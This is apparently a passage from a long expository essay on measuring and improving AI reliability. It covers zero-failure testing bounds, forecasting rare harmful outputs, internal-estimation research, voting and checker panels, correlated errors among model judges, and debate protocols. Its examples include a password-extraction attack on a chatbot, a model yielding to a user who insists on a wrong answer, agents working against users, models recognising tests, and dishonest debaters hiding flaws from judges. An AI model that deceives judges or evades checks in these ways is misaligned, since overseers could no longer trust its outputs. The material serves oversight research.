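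Another reply is to infer reliability from the system's structure. Engineers get very reliable hardware by running several less reliable parts in parallel, and they can do something similar with software by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers would claim a reliability roughly a thousand times better than the truth. Ruling this out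 by testing would take about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

Mathematical proof can replace some testing, but a proof is about a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, may not match the real world. Johnson and Butler recommend in *Design for Validation* that systems be designed from the start so that proofs and reliability calculations are tractable, for example by keeping the number of interacting components low. That advice is harder to follow with a neural network, because training, rather than the designer, determines what its parts do.

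*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard recognises that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability this way.

### When tests are cheap

These results set no fixed limit on what testing can show, because the number of feasible checks depends on how quickly each one runs, and some software can be checked very quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, tested a control algorithm automatically at 320 cases per second on each processor core. One core could therefore run the 4.61 million tests for a one-in-a-million claim at 99 per cent confidence in about four hours. A 32-core machine could try every possible input to a small program within a day. Most of the computing time went on the test oracle, the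 procedure that decides whether each answer is right. Without it, the program could run about a million cases per second, roughly 3,000 times faster.

Butler and Finelli had allowed for a similar exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, their 1.14-million-year test shrinks to about 1.3 years. They added that critical control systems rarely receive inputs so slowly, and a flight computer handles ten or more a second.

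In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after almost two decades and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that doubts about the test itself, such as whether the oracle judges outputs correctly, then limit how much anyone can claim. They also distinguished long tests without failures, which support a claim that failures are rare, from proofs and careful development, which support a claim that the program contains no faults at all. They express the second claim as a probability of perfection, and it suits a small program with an exact specification. An AI agent that writes reports or code usually has no exact specification to meet, and the oracle is often a person who needs five minutes to judge each output.

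### How much a pass is worth

The zero-failure bound applies to a process that produces many outputs. A reviewer with one long document needs to know whether that document is free of faults, and may have time to check only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak's model, whose figures for short and long documents illustrated the cost of a bad output, covers this case.

A document contains n claims and the reviewer checks b of them at random. A bad document contains f false claims. It passes if none of them is in the sample, which happens with probability

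q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to pick b claims out of n. For a document with two false claims this comes to (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1)). Bańka and Chudziak call q the bad-pass probability. A reviewer who has just passed a document needs a different number, the chance that a document which passed is sound. If a share g of all documents are sound, and sound documents always pass, then by Bayes' rule that chance is

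g / (g + (1 − g)q).

This is the predictive value of a pass. When q is 1, the check provides no information, and the formula equals g, the reviewer's confidence before the check.

The predictive value falls as documents get longer because five checks cover a smaller share of the claims, so q climbs towards 1. If half of all documents are sound and the bad ones contain two false claims each, a 10-claim document that passes a five-claim check is 82 per cent likely to be sound. For an 80-claim document the figure is 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the check. Over the same range, the share of documents that pass rises from 61 to 94 per cent although the share that are sound stays the same, so someone who tracked only the pass rate would wrongly conclude that the documents were improving.

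Solving the formula for the number of checks gives the smallest adequate budget. For a predictive value of 80 per cent when half of the documents are sound, q must be at most 0.25. If a bad document has two false claims, this takes at least 5 checks out of 10 claims or 40 out of 80, the figures given earlier. Fewer errors require more checks, and with a single false claim the reviewer of the 80-claim document has to check 60. If instead a fifth of the claims in a bad document are false, whatever its length, the predictive value of five checks falls only from 82 to 76 per cent as the document grows from 10 to 80 claims.

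Bańka and Chudziak's test on fact-checking datasets confirms this arithmetic, but it does not measure how well people review, because it used the datasets' own labels in place of a reviewer's judgement. The model assumes perfect judgement, random sampling and equally important claims. Of these, perfect judgement inflates the results most. A reviewer who recognised only 60 per cent of false claims would pass 16 per cent of documents with two false claims even after reading them in full, and the predictive value could not exceed 86 per cent at any budget.

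The answer also depends heavily on g. If 95 per cent of documents are sound, five checks of an 80-claim document raise confidence from 95 to about 95.6 per cent. A reviewer might reasonably decide that so small a gain isn't worth the time.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Random testing loses information when it records each output only as good or bad. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 per cent chance of answering it or a one-in-a-billion chance, and a single refusal looks the same either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that a small test would not show.

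Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, if they are looking for one particular answer, by reading that answer's probability off the model directly. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and most of the risk comes from the few largest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, −log(−log p) should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line using only the ten highest values in the test set, then extend it to larger numbers of queries.

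Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros from eight to four. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the worst query in 10,000 should reach 1 in 100, and the worst in 100,000 should reach 1 in 10. A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

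In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast 90,000 queries from 900. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

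The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a big relative error made little practical difference. A more realistic test sampled one model's full answers at least 100 times for each query and searched them for a telltale word. In that test, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 75 per cent of the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

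The method still requires a lot of checking. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 outputs to judge, which would take a person about four working years at five minutes each. It worked here because a computer could judge the outputs by looking up a probability or searching for a word. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, although Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their requests to the model. Their forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a widely used model can receive billions of queries a day.

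### Estimating failure from a model's internals

Some researchers want to avoid relying on sampled outputs altogether. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes to use the numbers inside a model to calculate how often it would fail. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) points out that samples can mislead when a capable system recognises the test.

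The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried this on small language models. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate the chance that a model would pick one particular, very unlikely token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Activation extrapolation looks at the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would be extreme enough to produce the output. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, and the team then moved to simpler networks where it could prove results.

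The newer work rests on a conjecture that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of ARC's researchers, states roughly that for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a way to estimate the network's behaviour from its weights that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC calls such methods mechanistic. They must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, as the zero-failure bound does.

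Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this can work in a simple case, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. An MLP is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues' algorithm starts from the average and spread of the inputs and, without running any input through the network, calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks the correlations between neurons and, for more precision, more complicated statistics of the same kind. The average at the last layer is the estimate.

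For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions were around 1,000 times more accurate, measured by mean squared error, than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, they were between 10 and 100 times more accurate. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on rare events, the case that matters most here, by changing the last step so that the network's output was 1 when a value passed a high threshold and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability of a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would use. If the event occurred in none of those samples, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability was below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent at probabilities of around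 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times too small for the samples to detect.

The networks in this experiment were untrained. When Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees for these estimates hold only for random weights. Training gives a network structure that a calculation based on randomness will miss, and a dangerous habit would be part of that structure. ARC plans to record the structure as it forms during training and use the record to correct the estimate. According to the *Mike's-Eye View* post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and has spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The estimator would also need a mathematical definition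 of failure, so this method too would miss a fault that no one can recognise or define.

In May 2026 ARC opened a public contest, run with the company AIcrowd, for better estimates on random networks. The final phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists a closing date of 17 October 2026. The contest does not cover trained networks, where AIcrowd calls the task "remarkably hard".

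## Repeated and combined checks

Checking every output once cannot bring the residual error rate below p(1 − d), the raw error rate times the share of faults the checker misses. A second checker can lower it further by catching some of the faults the first one missed. The team in the earlier example has a raw error rate of 1 per cent, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of faults and a target of 0.05 per cent. If a second reviewer also catches 90 per cent, and the two reviewers' misses are independent, only 0.01 per cent of outputs stay faulty. The team then meets its target for twice the price of a single review, but it may fall short if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

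### Majority voting

Voting applies the same idea to answers. If three copies of a system each err independently with probability e, the majority is wrong only when at least two err, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small. An error rate of 1 per cent therefore falls to about 0.03 per cent, at three times the cost.

Adding votes cuts the error rate exponentially. With voters who each err 10 per cent of the time, three votes leave an error rate of 2.8 per cent, five leave 0.86 per cent, seven 0.27 per cent and nine 0.09 per cent. Each extra pair of votes cuts the error to about a third, so a thousandfold reduction takes roughly a dozen more votes. The number of votes needed grows with log(1/error), whereas the number of tests needed to prove reliability grows with 1/error. Voting helps only if voters are right more than half the time, because below that a bigger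 panel is more likely to be wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small language model through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The model made a mistake roughly once in 1,000 moves, so a single run had essentially no chance of finishing cleanly. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of the model and kept sampling answers until one led all the others by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

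p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With p at 99.9 per cent and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The run finished without an error. By the same formula, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for a 95 per cent chance of success.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each position has one right move, the prompt contained the winning strategy, and software could compare answers exactly. Errors were still not fully independent. In a trial before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tried the same 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. By the zero-failure bound, that result still allows a double-error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million moves. If errors were independent, the first two answers in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The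 number was much higher when the model could give overlong answers and software repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding overlong and misformatted answers removed many of these double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano designed reliability amplification to address the failures that build up in a system made of many copies. It is meant for decisions that can't be settled by counting votes because they have no single right answer.

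One scheme samples three agents, each with a small probability ε of being bad, meaning that it would work against its users. The agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Two of the three are bad with probability about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. One is bad with probability about 3ε, and a random choice among the three proposals would then pick the bad agent's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be ε. The gain therefore depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal better than chance. If they always can, the failure rate falls to the order of ε². If they only sometimes can, it falls by some constant factor, and repeating the procedure can reduce it further.

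A series of decisions is harder because three good agents may start with three different plans, and choosing one commits the group to a plan that only one agent understands. If that agent later fails, the other two cannot carry on. Christiano argues that the agents must be able to build a shared plan that any of them could continue.

He listed several ways the method could fail. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a bad agent much cleverer than the other two could slip in flaws they would never anticipate. And an agent that has to argue about other proposals has less time to think about its own, so every round of voting reduces capability somewhat.

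That last cost leads to a condition for making a system both more capable and more reliable. Suppose combining many copies raises capability by Δ′ but multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of voting divides the failure rate by R but lowers capability by Δ. Alternating the two comes out ahead on both counts if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if combining copies makes failures ten times as common and each round of voting makes them a fifth as common, it takes about 1.4 rounds of voting to return the failure rate to its original level. The system still becomes more capable overall as long as those 1.4 rounds reduce capability by less than the combination added. Christiano thought the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

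His model assumes that an agent is bad with the same small probability on every question. If most copies get a particular question wrong, voting makes failure on that question more likely. Christiano treated making such questions much harder to find as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of the CeSIA textbook, suggests having three instances of one language model assess the same patient's symptoms and accepting a diagnosis that two of them share. This protects against occasional mistakes, but if the model tends to mistake a rare disease for a common one, all three instances will probably agree on the wrong diagnosis.

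### Checks that multiply the odds

If checking is easier than answering, a checker that approves or rejects an answer can improve reliability more than another vote can. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) measures the effect in odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Passing a check multiplies an answer's odds by Λ, the share of right answers the checker approves divided by the share of wrong answers it approves. A checker that approves 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a Λ of 4.

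Suppose a system is right 55 per cent of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 1.22. One check raises the odds to 4.9, which means 83 per cent of approved answers are right. A second independent check raises this to 95.1 per cent, a third to 98.7 per cent and a fifth to 99.92 per cent. Each check multiplies the odds by four, so the number of checks needed grows with log(1/error), as it does with voting.

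Aksu estimates that a plain vote among answers that are each right 55 per cent of the time would take about 1,400 samples to reach an error rate of 1 in 1,000. That figure comes from a cautious bound, and a closer calculation gives around 950. Five passes take a few dozen calls, including those needed to replace rejected answers. Checking takes fewer calls because the checker is right 80 per cent of the time, while the system it checks is right only 55 per cent of the time.

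A correct answer passes all five checks only a third of the time, so the system has to produce five or six answers for each one it accepts. An AI model can try again, but a manager who applied the same rule to employees' reports would send back two-thirds of the sound ones.

### Checking with regeneration

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol built a system in which a model writes an answer and n copies of a checker vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new one.

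The tests used two small tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a quadratic equation, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model went on to give a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, an older model played a customer service bot guarding a password, and one attack prompt extracted the password in 11 of 50 trials. Individual checkers approved 73 per cent of good answers and 21 per cent of bad ones on the maths task, and 95 per cent of good answers and 18 per cent of bad ones on the password task.

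Watts and Sokol used these rates to predict how failures fall as spending rises. If every bad answer were equally likely to fool a checker, each tenfold reduction in failures would add about 3.5 to 4 times the cost of one unchecked answer. But some bad answers are much more convincing than others. When they allowed for this by using the approval rate of each answer in their sample, each tenfold reduction added about 10 times that cost on the maths task and 13 times on the password task. Predicted failures still fall exponentially with spending, and they extend the curve to one failure in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the maths task and 160 times on the password task.

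The experiments were much smaller than that. With six checkers, the failure rate fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent on the maths task, at 6.6 times the cost, and from 22 to 3.2 per cent on the password task. Watts and Sokol give the approval threshold as four, but their predictions match their formula only if the threshold is three.

In the password results, the extra checkers also added little to detection. The panel rejected 136 of the 168 leaks it saw, or 81 per cent, while a single checker had rejected 82 per cent in the first sample. Six independent checkers should have rejected at least 92 per cent. The first sample had only 11 leaks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same few leaks fooled most of the checkers. The panel did reduce false alarms. It rejected one good reply out of 969, whereas a single checker would have rejected about one in 20.

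Watts and Sokol state that the prediction of one failure in a trillion holds only if the answer checkers approve most often is safe. Nobody can confirm this for every answer a model might give. A bad answer that appears once in 1,000 tries and convinces nearly every checker would probably not appear in a sample of 100, and it could then account for most of the remaining failures.

### The floor that shared mistakes set

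If all checkers share a blind spot that affects a fraction s of items, a panel of any size gets those items wrong, so its error rate cannot fall below s. If s is 1 in 1,000, a team that spends enough to cut all other errors to one in a million still has an error rate of about 1 in 1,000.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared errors affect a majority vote among nine voters who each err 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96 per cent of cases. If the voters instead all rely on the same bad evidence in one case out of ten, and each errs 80 per cent of the time in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57 per cent of cases overall. Adding more voters could only bring that down towards 10 per cent.

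Agreement also becomes less informative. In that example, unanimous verdicts from the nine voters are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the bad evidence misleads 90 per cent of voters, that figure rises to 24 per cent, and a more accurate checker does more good by re-examining unanimous verdicts than by settling close votes.

With checkers that approve or reject, a shared blind spot can make extra checks harmful. The table shows the share of approved answers that are wrong when Aksu's example is changed only so that 1 wrong answer in 100 gets past every check. The checker still approves 20 per cent of wrong answers overall.

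| Passes | All errors independent | 1 wrong answer in 100 always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.32% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 1.3 million | 7.1% |

The error rate rises after the fourth pass because each further check rejects a fifth of the remaining correct answers and almost none of the remaining wrong ones. A team that looked only at the approval verdicts would see the checking get stricter and have no sign that the error rate was rising.

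Aksu proves that a large vote fails only on items where shared causes make voters more likely to be wrong than right, so correlation does not always create an error floor. If shared causes make some items harder but leave voters better than chance on all of them, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

Researchers usually summarise the dependence as an effective number of votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items, the panel's vote share varies as much as that of

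n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. It measures how much evidence a panel provides, and does not by itself reveal where the floor is.

### How often language models err together

Running several copies of one model is the cheapest way to fill a panel, but adding more copies has limited benefit. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (2014) models voting among Go-playing programs. In its model, a team of copies of one program keeps making a significant number of mistakes however large it grows, while a diverse team approaches perfect play. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using models from different companies to add diversity helps much less than it should.

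*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that grades others by its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models.

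Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. For oversight, it matters more how often a whole panel fails together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, against a predicted 99.99 per cent.

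Kohli's panel also scored about the same as its best single model (72.0 per cent against 71.8), and on two similar sets of questions it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them in other established ways, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. These figures may overstate the floor for ordinary work. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the 51 shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

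Voting also did badly on legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Weak models lower the accuracy of a simple vote even when errors are independent, so correlated errors may not fully explain the vote's low score. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a checker who could recognise the right answer when shown it could have scored much higher than the vote.

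Newer and better models do not seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40).

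Mixing strong and weak models made their votes more independent. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. This did not always make the panel more accurate, because the small models were wrong a third of the time. On one dataset the mixed panel scored 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent of the three strongest models alone. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3 per cent to 68.0.

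The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, based on earlier research on other forecasts. An event that surprises everyone produces correlated errors in any group, so forecasting probably overstates how correlated errors would be in code review.

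### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of checks per item wastes money if the value of another check depends on what earlier checks have revealed. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured that value directly. Repeated checks by one model had an error overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for variants within one model family and 0.32 for models from different families. As the overlap fell, the extra information from a second check rose from 0.013 to 0.046 to 0.091. Two standard measures of association in the same results move in the opposite direction from the overlap, which makes the exact figures hard to interpret.

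Their method, VStress-CA, uses a set of items with known answers to estimate how much each available checker would add to the verdicts already in hand. After every check it updates the probability that the item is good. If that probability is high enough or low enough, it stops and gives a verdict. Otherwise it runs the checker that offers the most new information per unit of cost, provided the budget allows it and the gain is large enough. If no checker qualifies, it declines to judge the item, which a team could pass to a person. If verdicts in use start to look different from those on the known items, the method switches from its learned preferences to a simpler rule, which stops only when the remaining votes cannot change the majority.

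Hu and colleagues compared three ways to allocate about 5,120 checks. One check on each of 5,120 items gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good items and on bad ones) of 60.5 per cent. Five checks on each of 1,024 items gave 63.8 per cent. VStress-CA averaged 3.4 checks per item, covered 1,497 items and reached 65.4 per cent. This was a small gain over five fixed checks, but it covered almost 50 per cent more items. In a separate simulation, they made the errors of five checkers increasingly similar, and the benefit of a five-way vote over a single check fell steadily from 11 percentage points to zero.

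Stopping rules of this kind depend on labelled items, and a lower floor requires more of them. Kohli's floor of 5 per cent was easy to see in 1,000 questions. To show that its checkers fail together on fewer than 1 item in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 items with trustworthy answers and no joint failures among them. It may have to repeat the test whenever it replaces a model in the panel.

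## Mathematical results on how little a judge must read in a debate

Repeated checks and votes can make a verdict more reliable, but each checker still has to judge the whole answer. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge is meant to settle only the disputed point. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and theorists have since tried to work out how few questions the judge can ask and still reach the right verdict.

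In the usual mathematical model, a debater called Alice proposes and defends an answer, and her opponent, Bob, attacks it. The judge is a simple procedure that reads some of what they write. When the answer depends on human judgement, theorists represent that judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step without showing how. For instance, the judge might ask the oracle whether a lawyer would accept a particular clause. The number of such questions measures the human effort.

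### Cross-examination

Cross-examination began as a way to stop debaters from making vague statements and choosing the most convenient meaning later. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains that the organisers save a copy of the debater who makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy afterwards. The copy does not know what has been said since, so a dishonest debater must settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction.

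Theorists use a simpler version, in which Alice commits herself by writing out a whole computation. Suppose a circuit can answer a yes-or-no question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice says the circuit's final output is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose output he says does not follow from its inputs. The judge looks up that gate and its two inputs in Alice's list and applies the gate's rule. If Alice's value is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

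If the true output is 1 and Alice's list ends in 0, at least one gate in the list must be wrong given its inputs, because a list with no wrong gates would end in the true output. If Alice is right and her list is honest, every gate Bob could name passes the check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits this takes. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. The judge reads the log₂(size) bits Bob needs to name one gate, where size is the number of gates, and three more to check it, so the total is at most log₂(size) + 3. That is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and 33 for a billion.

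The measure doesn't count what the debaters write, and in this example Alice writes a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method with a much shorter debate, in which Alice and Bob trace a path back from the circuit's output to one bit of the question. The judge reads one bit for each layer of gates and then the bit at the end of the path. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits instead of 23.

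Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's work. When the judge would have to do a long calculation at the end of a debate, Alice can write it out instead, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. These problems include everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

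The fixed multiple depends on the problem. If the judge's calculation on a million-bit question needed n³ gates, the judge would read up to 63 bits. If every bit of the question can matter, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, because a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different places. Picking places at random and accepting some risk of error can save at most three bits.

### What the 23 bits leave out

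The number of bits a judge reads is a poor guide to how much time a human judge would need. Twenty of the 23 bits give the address of the disputed gate, and checking the other three is trivial. In a contract, the disputed step might be whether a court would let one clause override another, and a lawyer might need a week to find that one-bit answer. The theorem assumes that the question has an exact definition known to everyone involved and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgement would change the count and whether debates between real language models would need as few queries.

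The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need that for a circuit with a million gates, since he can check Alice's list line by line. But some computations are too long for anyone to write out. For these, theorists use a recursive debate, in which Alice states what the computation would look like halfway through and Bob picks the half that contains an error. They repeat this until one step remains, so 40 halvings are enough for a trillion steps. Bob has to know which half to pick every time, and a real AI system may not always know.

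### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often win by making the flaw in their argument hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but finding its factors takes vastly more work. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick some value X and say the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, because a reliable way to tell would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of this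 form.

The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater defends that subclaim and keeps choosing more in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made many false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

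A long honest argument can be hard to tell from a flawed one. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument laid out. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 60 independent steps is only 55 per cent sure that all of them hold. If the honest debater says that the steps are probably fine and the dishonest one insists that there is a mistake somewhere, the judge has little basis for choosing between them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument must be short, or so robust that only many errors could overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

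### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to have one debater, Alice, write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, predicts how people would judge each step and names one that he thinks is wrong. Only that step goes to a human rater. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, but the number of human judgements does not grow. People give judgements only during training. Once the system is in use, its operators trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

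Cryptographers already have methods that let one untrusted machine convince a weak checker of the result of a huge computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind these methods fail when the computation includes a black box such as human judgement. Adding a second debater makes checking possible again.

Another version of the protocol treats each human answer as random, because people can answer the same question differently. In one example, a system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

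The number of raters does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. It grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can shift when the probabilities of the human answers shift slightly. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to one question. The proof is not optimised to reduce this number, but the protocol tests Alice's probability to within 1 in 600, and any poll would need several hundred thousand answers to be that precise.

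The amount of work the debaters must do is also a problem. For software, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) warns that a version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

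Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), returns to skipping steps but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into q subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one to pursue and predicts whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The judge checks her prediction against Bob's estimates at the next level down or, in the last round, against a human judgement. If she is right about the direction, she earns points, with more points for larger errors in Bob's estimate.

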